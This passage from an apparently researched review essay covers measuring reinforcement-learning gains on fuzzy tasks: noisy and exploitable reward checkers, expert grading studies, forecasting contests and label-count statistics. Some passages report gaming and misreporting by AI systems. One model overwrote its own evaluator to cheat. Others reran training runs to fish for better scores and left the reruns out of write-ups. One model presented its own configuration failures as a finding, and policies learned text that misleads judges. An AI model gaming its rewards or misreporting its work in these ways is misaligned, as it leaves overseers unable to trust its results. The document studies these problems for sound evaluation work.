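Performance dropped substantially at rates of 40 per cent and above. The losses at lower rates were small but uncertain. At 20 per cent, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 problems.

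The advantage formula explains why this much noise does little harm. In the earlier example with four right answers out of sixteen, each right answer had an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Reversing every reward reverses the signs. If this happens a fifth of the time, the average advantage of a right answer is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73, or 1.04, and that of a wrong one is −0.35. The signal is 0.6 times as strong, but on average it still favours right answers. This factor of 0.6 is Youden's J, since sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) organises its experiments around J. According to Gupta and Joshi, its theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when J is zero and collapse when J is negative.

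The effect of noise depends on its pattern as well as its rate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10 per cent of answers independently, the best score fell by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 points when they reversed whole groups, though only two runs support that comparison. Independent errors scramble the order of answers within a group.

It is unclear whether false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues among those who advise developers to worry more about false acceptances, but Plesner and colleagues say in the current text of their paper that their experiment cannot settle the question. Either error gave every answer in a group the same reward (0 for a false rejection, 1 for a false acceptance), so the policy learned nothing from that group, and swapping the two error rates made no difference. *Rate or Fate?* provides better evidence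 because errors affected each answer independently. With J at 0.3, the trained model solved 16.0 per cent of problems when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 per cent when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 per cent with correct rewards. The difference between the two error types is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from one 3-billion-parameter model.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

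Random errors do little harm partly because the policy cannot make them more likely, but a real test suite with a gap accepts the same bad program every time. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent errors.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built consistent errors into a program that checked sums. False rejections mostly caused delay, because the model learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model began answering in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. False acceptances were more dangerous. With a correct checker, a model reached 85.6 per cent accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent, and when the word was "python", it collapsed to 0.6 per cent.

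Egashira and colleagues explain the contrast by what tended to accompany each word. Answers beginning "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, whereas those mentioning Python tended to contain imitation code followed by a made-up result. To measure this they average the true advantage of all answers that contain the feature:

conditional advantage = average, over answers with the feature, of the advantage a perfect checker would give

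A common feature with a negative value led to collapse, and one with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative value usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them. The overall error rate did not predict the outcome well. A checker that accepted sums slightly above or below the right answer, within a set distance, caused a plateau. A checker that accepted errors on only one side made fewer false acceptances at the start but led to a worse result, apparently because it taught the policy to aim too high or too low.

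Real test suites may be less dangerous than these invented checkers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 programming problems, once with the original tests (about three per problem) and once with about a hundred other tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about 48 per cent of the suspect answers they rewarded turned out to be wrong. Yet the two trained versions scored only 0.20 points apart on new problems, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points. The rate of false acceptances did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The model seems to have been rewarded for errors it would have made anyway, without learning to exploit the tests.

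The experiment ran for 400 training steps on short problems, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable policy might find loopholes that these models could not. Gupta and Joshi summarise one experiment in which a small model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solving 1.2 per cent of problems.

Zhang also measured success with tests, so the result doesn't show whether the code was readable. When the reward comes only from tests, a clumsy solution that passes gets the same reward as a clean one, so training doesn't favor the change that a maintainer would merge. It is unknown whether this makes a policy's code worse over time or just fails to improve it. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found audits of the tests used for agents that work on whole projects, but no study of how errors in those tests affect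 training.

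## Expert grading of whole pieces of work, and outcomes that arrive later

The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code decided whether they would merge it, as they would with a colleague's work. Experts can also judge a research paper or a business document by asking whether the whole thing is good enough to use. Such a judgment is closer to what people want from the work than a test suite or rubric score is, but it takes so long that most studies are small.

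### Do benchmarks leave out fuzzy work?

One reason to pay for such grading is an argument that ordinary benchmarks make models look better at long projects than they are. It has three premises:

1. Fuzzy tasks cost a lot to grade, so benchmarks mostly leave them out.
2. Models do best on tasks where they can check their own progress.
3. Long projects contain more fuzzy work than the long tasks in benchmarks do.

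For example, suppose a model succeeds at 80 per cent of checkable tasks and 30 per cent of fuzzy ones. It would score 75 per cent on a benchmark where a tenth of the tasks are fuzzy, but succeed at only 55 per cent of the tasks in a real project where half are fuzzy. Measured gains can be distorted too. If training adds 15 points on checkable tasks and nothing on fuzzy ones, the benchmark score rises by 13.5 points and the success rate on the project by 7.5. If training helps equally with both, the benchmark gain matches the gain on the project, though the benchmark score is still too high.

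The first premise fits the research on whether AI can do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 such evaluations and experiments. A program or language model scores 12 of them, and only three use human reviewers. The researchers chose which work to list and were making the same point, but their own study also shows why human review is rare, since experts took days to grade each paper and the study could cover only two.

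The second premise is about what a model can check while it works, which is narrower than what a benchmark can grade. A hidden test suite makes a task easy to grade, but a model that can't run the tests can't use them to improve its answer. The company Prime Intellect ran 18 models 153 times on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with fast feedback. Kirgis and colleagues cite this as a task on which agents have beaten human experts. But tasks like this are also the easiest for developers to use in reinforcement learning, so the models may have done well because of practice rather than because they could check their progress.

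The third premise has the least evidence behind it. It rests on the impressions of people who do such work, not on a measurement of what share of tasks in real projects are fuzzy.

An opposing view is that long, ambitious tasks with clear goals already exercise fuzzy skills, because the model still has to decide what to try first, how to spend its budget and when to give up on an approach. This seems right about failures, since a model that fails such a task may well have lacked judgment. It is less convincing about successes, because a model that can see its score can make up for poor judgment by trying hundreds of things and keeping the best. It can't do this when there is no score.

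### Capturing tasks from real work

If grading costs too much, one possible remedy is to collect tasks from work that people are already doing. Before starting a task, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down the broad goal. After finishing, the engineer saves the solution. A language model then turns the goal into full instructions for an agent and a list of criteria for a judge, and the engineer checks both. The agent attempts the task from the saved copy, and the judge or the engineer grades the result.

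An engineer who has just done a task can grade an agent's attempt quickly by asking whether it could have replaced their own work. If grading an attempt takes 5 per cent as long as the task did, grading 20 attempts takes as long as doing the task.

The saving comes with some loss of validity. Working out what is wanted is often the fuzziest part of a task, and instructions written after the work is done have already settled it. A grader who has just solved a problem one way may also undervalue a different solution. And the method doesn't suit the fuzziest work, such as exploratory research, which is hard to judge quickly even for someone who has just done it.

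### Blind comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers far more kinds of work. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across nine sectors of the American economy. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, an average of five per occupation. Experts compared a model's finished document with a professional's without being told which was which. By 2025 the best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality.

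Blind comparison prevents graders from marking work down because a machine produced it, but it doesn't make them agree. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time. Choosing between two documents at random would give about 50 per cent agreement.

How agreement varied across models matters more for claims about training than the narrow gap between 71 and 66. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so the grading is least dependable for the strong models that developers most want to compare. The automated grader also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models, which is a reason to doubt that grading stays constant when a developer uses a judge from its own model family.

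A comparison also can't show whether either document was good enough to use. A model could win half the time against professionals whose work a client would send back, or lose every time and still produce acceptable work.

### Grading against a staff standard

The research group Epoch AI asks whether a model's work is good enough. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed repeatedly testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work. In October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt per task with no human help.

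The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee, and the criteria that a model met may have been the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgment, which is in line with the second premise above.

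In the next round, in November, hand grading separated two models that had roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let them do the grading.

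October's sample is too small to establish a 17-point difference very firmly. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points, as large as the difference itself. That margin doesn't account for differences between graders, which could be large in work such as graphic design.

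The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they call it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, and instead choose fields where they expect the best models to matter most. Both rankings could be right for their own tasks, because two models with different strengths can have the same average score on one set of tasks and very different averages on another. The November result therefore doesn't by itself show that benchmarks overstate ability.

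The finding that no model could reliably do Epoch's work unaided is much better supported, because it doesn't depend on a close comparison. But the choice of tasks contributed to it. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If a benchmark drops tasks once models learn to do them, models will keep failing the tasks that remain.

### Asking the people who answered the question first

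Research is harder to grade because few people are qualified to judge a new result. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review. But when the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.33, close to that of the HealthBench physicians. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one acceptance.

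Kirgis and colleagues tried another approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, and each paper's authors graded the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tabular data can detect changes in the character of that data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for its running costs and separate credit for experiments.

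The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. They went wrong when those ideas ran into problems. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal existed. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

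Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents fail. An agent whose papers were accepted 78 per cent of the time would still be rejected twice in a row one time in 20. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

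Still, the faults were clear and objective. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. Many of the same problems appeared when another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was run on the second question with different software. The study is therefore better evidence of the ways these agents fail than of how often they fail.

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections as the experts. This does not show that an AI judge of research quality could supply rewards for training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewer may simply reject everything. In that case its specificity would be perfect, but its sensitivity and J would both be zero, and a policy could learn nothing from its verdicts. To find out, they would need to give it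 good papers as well.

### An unseen human method as a yardstick

The quality of research becomes easier to measure if the goal is to improve a number and people have already shown how far it can be improved. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment based on this idea. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The yardstick was a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The measure was the share of the human method's gain that a model achieved:

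share of gain = (model's method − baseline) ÷ (human method − baseline)

If the baseline scores 50, the human method 60 and the model's method 51.5, the model's method achieves 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's actual share was also 15 per cent. A more generous calculation gave 35 per cent, but Sol's method made training much slower, and the 15 per cent figure compares the methods after similar training times. Fable 5's method brought practically no improvement.

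Fable's result may not reflect the ability of the underlying model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention. Comparison with a published method is also a demanding test, because the published method worked and many human attempts at the same problem presumably did not. A model could therefore fall well short of the published method and still match a typical researcher's attempt.

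Expert judgment was still needed even when the models had a score to improve. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. Epoch's researchers had to read the records and decide which gains to exclude. By contrast, when Sol worked on the open-ended question for Kirgis and colleagues, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. Having a visible score may have led the models to inflate it, but the two experiments differ too much to establish that.

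The experiment also weakens the second premise, that models do best where they can check their progress. These models could measure their progress and still made little. The experiment gives some support to the opposing view, because a task with a clear numerical goal exposed the models' lack of research judgment.

A human paper stops being a fair comparison once models have trained on it. Newer models had probably seen this one in training, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it. Each new generation of models therefore needs to be tested against a new result that is unpublished or very recent.

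### Waiting for the outcome

Some work can be scored against later events, without anyone having to judge its quality. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance, the forecast can be scored once it is known whether the event happened, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. The forecasting website Metaculus uses this method to compare AI systems, known as bots, with professional forecasters.

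Forecasting contests often score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80 per cent, and one forecaster says 80 while another says 60. If scores are natural logarithms multiplied by 100, the first forecaster scores 29 points more than the second if the event happens and 69 points less if it doesn't. The first forecaster leads by about nine points per question on average but scores worse on one question in five. It would take about 70 such questions for the average lead to exceed its 95 per cent margin of error.

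The table gives the results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Negative scores mean the team of bots did worse than the team of professionals.

| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
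| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That value implies a margin of about six points either way, so the result rules out a gap like the one in 2025 but not a lead of a few points for either side. The result also applies only to the ten best bots; a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a separate comparison, also found the best models about level with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

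Forecasting is another awkward case for the second premise. A forecaster gets no feedback on a new forecast until the event, but a system can practise on a large scale with questions about past events, whose answers are known.

Outcomes are a limited measure of ability even in forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were, so scores can only rank forecasters against one another. Some ForecastBench questions also show forecasters a market's current estimate, so a model could score well on them by copying that estimate rather than making its own forecast.

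Few other fuzzy targets have outcomes as easy to use as those in forecasting. Metaculus has many separate questions that each get a definite answer within months, and a forecast seldom affects the event. Medical advice is meant to affect the outcome, and patients recover or get worse for many other reasons. If better advice raised recovery from 60 to 65 per cent, a trial would need about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With research ideas and maintainable code, nobody sees what would have happened with a different idea or program, and the model can easily be replaced before the outcome is known. Both of the leading models in Epoch's October round had successors in the November round.

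### What reinforcement learning contributed

These studies, like METR's study of maintainers' decisions, compare released products rather than one model before and after training, so none of them isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude's best average in Epoch's tests rose from 65 per cent with Fable 5.1 to 82 per cent with Fable 5.2. Even if the whole rise is real, it could come from more reinforcement learning, different initial training, a larger model or more time spent reasoning before each answer. The makers of Metaculus bots can also improve a bot by changing only the software around its model.

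Such changes can affect the quality of the work considerably without any further training. Before their main experiments, Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same two questions with its reasoning turned off. The papers were so much worse that the researchers didn't send them to the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning, more context and better supporting software all improved performance on GDPval.

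Outside researchers can rarely do better, because they usually have access only to the released model. A developer could have experts grade work from checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, with everything else the same, but it would need many more tasks than these studies used. If the difference between checkpoints varied from task to task by 25 points, as in the earlier example, reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 100 tasks, roughly nine times Epoch's 11.

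## What a defensible claim would require

The methods needed to compare checkpoints soundly already exist, and official guidance recommends several of them. But few published evaluations use even the simplest, and the guidance barely covers models trained on a judge's grades.

### Present practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

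| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used a judge for at least some grading | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used human ratings for at least some grading | 13.0% |

A definition didn't always settle what a quality meant, since 47.8 per cent of the definitions concerned qualities with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. The lack of uncertainty estimates matters most when differences are small. If two models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between their scores is almost ten percentage points.

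The survey probably understates how common judges are now, because it stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale like kappa, so even benchmark quality is fairly hard to rate consistently.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the target, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, disclose the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and argue for the benchmark's validity. Their advice on contamination comes closest to the problem with reinforcement learning. Contamination usually means that a model has seen the test questions before, but Bean and colleagues argue that any popular benchmark develops a similar problem because researchers keep the techniques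 that raise its score. Training a policy against a judge similar to the one used for evaluation has the same effect, but takes days instead of years.

### Official guidance

NIST, the US government's standards institute, has written two documents on automated tests of language models. The first, AI 800-2, recommends practices for running the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it as an initial draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. International guidance from July still cited the draft. It covers defining objectives, analysing uncertainty, sharing data and qualifying claims, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

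The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run every task several times. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time may always fail on the same tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, or it may fail unpredictably. Repeating the tasks measures how consistent a finished model is, but not whether a second training run would produce an equally good model.

The second document, AI 800-3, is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. A claim about training needs this distinction. Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 30. Its benchmark accuracy is 70 per cent with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is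 70 per cent give or take nine points, because another hundred questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability. This often narrows the intervals but requires more assumptions. They demonstrate it with 22 language models on three benchmarks that have answer keys, so no judge's errors are involved. If a judge scored a hard-to-verify quality instead, the same method would estimate the score the judge would give on all similar questions, which could still be far from the true value.

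The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators check a judge against human grades on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges and prediction-powered inference, and recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on questions other than those used for the reported result. The network of government bodies has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

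This is good advice for comparing ordinary models, but it has two gaps when one of the models has trained on a judge's grades. The guidance doesn't require checking the judge on a sample of each model's outputs, so a developer who checked it only on the original model's outputs could claim to have followed the guidance. It also states that using the same criteria, rubrics and graders ensures a comparison of the outputs themselves. The false-gain example is a counterexample, because a frozen judge scored the trained model 12 points higher when nothing had improved. The guidance warns that a model trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score too high, but it doesn't give the same warning about a model trained on the grades of a similar judge.

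### Before anyone grades

To close those gaps, the developer should first write down the claim about training and the quantity that would support it. The claim might be, "Among questions that patients send to this service, physicians would approve a larger share of the final checkpoint's answers than of the original model's." That sentence specifies the questions, the graders, the standard and the two models. Committing to these in advance keeps the developer from later substituting a weaker claim, such as one based on a judge's score. The developer should also state the smallest gain worth having, because with enough data even a half-point gain becomes statistically significant.

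The next step is to fix the analysis in advance, which researchers call preregistration. The International Network describes a version in which evaluators draft and review their report of the results before they start work with the model. Preregistration guards against picking the most flattering of many possible results. Suppose a developer grades 20 equally good checkpoints on 200 outputs each, using different prompts for each checkpoint, and half of all outputs are good. The highest-scoring checkpoint will on average score 6.6 percentage points above its true rate by luck alone. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and grading it on another removes this bias. The plan should also specify how to count refusals and unfinished answers, since a change in either can create or erase a small gain.

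The developer also has to keep the graders that supply the reward separate from those that evaluate the trained model. Otherwise the evaluation may repeat errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Using a different judge is not enough if that judge labelled the training judge's examples, wrote the training rubrics or helped choose the checkpoint. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one kind of separation, a NIST programme that tests models on blind data. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising answers, but a policy that has learned a style the judge overrates can still use it on questions it has never seen.

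### Grading the checkpoints

Experts then grade a random sample of outputs from every checkpoint being compared, without knowing which checkpoint produced each output. This is the main protection against a failure of constancy. Each expert should grade the same number of outputs from every checkpoint, so that a strict grader lowers all the checkpoints' scores equally.

Even if the source is hidden, graders may recognize the trained model's answers if training has made them three times as long, as it did in the medical experiment with the strong judge. Shortening the answers would change what is being tested. The developer can at least ask the graders afterwards to guess which answers came from the trained model, and report how often they were right.

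Evaluators can also use the expert grades to see how the judge's errors have changed. In a closing checklist, Fiedler asks evaluators to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and ΔJ for each comparison, all with intervals. These figures help evaluators avoid trusting a judge that got the right answer by luck. In Fiedler's results for law questions, Gemma 3 answered 33.4 per cent correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 30.8 per cent, a difference of 2.6 points. Mistral Large, acting as judge, gave them raw scores of 72.3 and 69.8 per cent, a difference of 2.5 points. That difference was almost exactly right, but the judge had overestimated each model by 39 points, and its J was below 0.2 for both. The other judge was much better, with a J of about 0.4 to 0.5, yet its raw scores put the wrong model ahead by four points.

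When the diagnostics are bad, Fiedler's advice is to weaken the claim, not to switch to whichever method gives the most favourable estimate.

If the training used a rubric, experts should grade both with and without it to guard against rubric failure. They should give the overall grade first, because an expert who has just used the rubric will tend to look for the same things again. If the rubric grade rises while the overall grade falls, the developer has shown that the policy follows the rubric better, but has also found evidence against the second claim.

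### What an average can hide

A random sample is the right way to estimate an average but an inefficient way to find deception. Suppose 3 per cent of a policy's outputs contain text that misleads the judge. An expert would have to read about 100 random outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. But if the misleading text succeeds in raising scores, those outputs will be among the highest-scoring. If they all fall in the top-scoring tenth, they make up 30 per cent of it, and reading ten random outputs from it gives a 97 per cent chance of finding one. The developer should therefore separately read the highest-scoring outputs and those on which the training judge's and reference judge's scores differ most. The developer must exclude these outputs from the estimate of average quality because they are not a random sample.

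The readers should also look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The International Network asks evaluators to report such signs, but adds that not finding any proves little, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Recognising a test matters most if training has made the model reward-seeking.

The last step is to repeat the training. One run can show that one checkpoint is better than the original, but a claim that the training method works covers all the checkpoints it might produce. In the experiments that dropped criteria at random, two runs of the same method differed by 3.1 points, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 2.2 points. If that figure is right and the developer has to estimate it from the runs, the method's average score would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points with three runs and 2.7 with five. More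 grading of a single run can't reduce this uncertainty.

A developer who does five training runs instead of one can divide the same number of expert grades among them, but the four extra runs take more computation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one run with a reasoning judge used about 7,700 processor-hours, so four more would take about 31,000.

### How many expert grades it takes

The number of grades depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the difference between two checkpoints to within five points, with 95 per cent confidence. The checkpoints answer different random prompts, and each succeeds about half the time. If v is the variance that one human label contributes and n is the number of labels for each model, the margin is:

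1.96 × √(2v ÷ n)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives about 3,070 × v. If the judge can grade as many outputs as the developer likes, the methods differ only in v.

For human grading alone, v is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), the variance of a yes-or-no result with a probability of one half, so the developer needs about 770 labels per model.

If the developer adds a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, J is 0.7. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels to estimate the judge's two error rates. If half of the labels fall on good outputs and half on bad ones, v is 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.7², or 0.26, and the developer needs about 800 labels per model, slightly more than without a judge.

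With PPI++, the saving depends on the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that if human grading alone needs n* labels and the correlation is ρ (rho), then a judge can reduce the number to no less than:

n* × (1 − ρ²)

Here the correlation equals J, which gives 770 × 0.51, or about 390 labels per model. In this symmetrical case Rogan-Gladen needs exactly 1/J² times as many labels as PPI++, so the gap widens quickly as the judge gets worse:

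| Method | J = 0.4 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grading alone | 770 | 770 | 770 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | 4,030 | 800 | 180 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 650 | 390 | 150 |

Kim's figure is a minimum, and a developer gets close to it only with many judged outputs. With 10,000 judged outputs from each model, the developer needs about 410 labels, and with 2,000, about 480. The developer also has to estimate J from a pilot study, and a pilot on the original model's outputs may overestimate J for the trained model's. With PPI++, this mistake widens the margin only modestly. If J turned out to be 0.4 for the trained model instead of 0.7, the same 390 labels per model would give a margin of 5.8 points instead of 5.

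A good judge therefore roughly halves the human work. The only way to save much more is to share one calibration set between the models. By Fiedler's variance formula, 40 shared labels would add a margin of error of only about 1.6 points to an estimated gain of five. But if the judge's specificity were 0.85 for the original model and 0.78 for the trained one, the shared correction would show a gain of five points where there was none. To measure that seven-point fall in specificity to within seven points, experts would have to grade about 470 outputs from each model to get the 235 or so bad ones needed. Checking that sharing is safe therefore takes more expert work than labeling outputs from both models and using PPI++.

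If the margin of error is five points and the true gain is also five points, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain, the developer needs about twice as many labels, or 800 per model with PPI++.

Giving both checkpoints the same prompts can reduce the number of labels needed. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, human grading alone needs half as many labels, about 385 per model. Adding the judge then saves fewer labels. In Li's paired comparisons of agents, PPI++ narrowed the intervals by an amount equivalent to saving only 10 to 24 per cent of the labels.

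### Is this too expensive?

If a physician takes ten minutes to grade an answer, 780 labels take 130 hours. That is a small expense for a company that trains large models, but a large one for a university group. If the same design were used for research papers that take two days each to review, one expert would have to work every day for more than four years, and no one is likely to pay for that.

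Some methods need fewer human labels. *PRECISE*, by Amazon's Divekar and Majumder, used prediction-powered inference to evaluate search results with as few as 100 human-annotated queries. With 100 labels per model, the judge in the main example would give a margin of about ten points, which is enough to confirm a large gain but not a small one. Kim also proposes collecting more human grades on the kinds of output where the judge predicts experts badly. This can help because agreement varies widely. In one study Kim cites, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. But Kim calculates that this method reduces the number of labels needed by at most 13 per cent, and by barely 2 per cent when the judge's performance is more even.

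A developer who can afford expert grades for only the original model's outputs can still report how much the judge would have to change to explain the result. Suppose the raw score from the judge above rises from 50 to 64 per cent. If the outputs did not improve and the judge's sensitivity stayed the same, its rate of accepting bad outputs must have risen from 15 to 43 per cent. If it also began to accept every good output, a rise to 28 per cent would be enough. Readers can then decide whether a change of that size is believable. This is much weaker evidence than measured error rates, but more informative than a raw score with a narrow interval.

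### When experts disagree

The protocol treats experts' grades as correct, yet experts often disagree about fuzzy targets. Defining the quantity to include that disagreement partly solves the problem. For example, "the share of answers that a randomly chosen physician would approve" has a true value even if physicians split on every answer. Bean and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the spread of ratings instead of reducing it to one label. The grading form should also let experts record when they think more than one grade is reasonable.

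On a fixed budget, it is usually better to grade more outputs once each than to have several experts grade each output. If a kappa of 0.36, as among the HealthBench physicians, is treated as the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between outputs, the average score from two grades on each of 200 outputs has 36 per cent more variance than the average from one grade on each of 400. Most outputs need only one grader, and a smaller set with two is enough to measure disagreement.

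The number of experts matters as well as the number of grades, because some physicians may prefer the trained model's longer answers while others dislike them. Suppose physicians differ in how much more often they accept the trained model's answers, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. An average over four physicians then has a margin of error of about 16 points, however many answers they grade. With twenty physicians, the margin is about five. A developer with only four should limit the claim to those four, or show that they agree closely about which model is better.

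### When experts cannot tell

The hardest case is work that experts can't judge reliably, such as a long argument with a subtle mistake. Neither PPI++ nor Kim's calculation can correct for experts' mistakes, because both treat the experts' grades as correct. A fair comparison then also requires the experts' error rates to be the same for both models. Suppose half of each model's outputs are bad, and experts accept all the good ones. If they also accept 10 per cent of the original model's bad outputs and 30 per cent of the trained model's, they will report a ten-point gain even though the share of good outputs hasn't changed.

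The developer can have experts spend much longer reviewing a random subset of outputs from both the original and trained models. If the longer review lowers the trained model's acceptance rate more than the original's, the shorter review missed more of the trained model's errors. The developer can also plant mistakes in some outputs and count how many the experts find, although planted mistakes may be easier to spot than those that training has made hard to notice. Finally, the developer can use questions that have known answers but are new to both the model and the experts, as Epoch AI did with an unseen training method.

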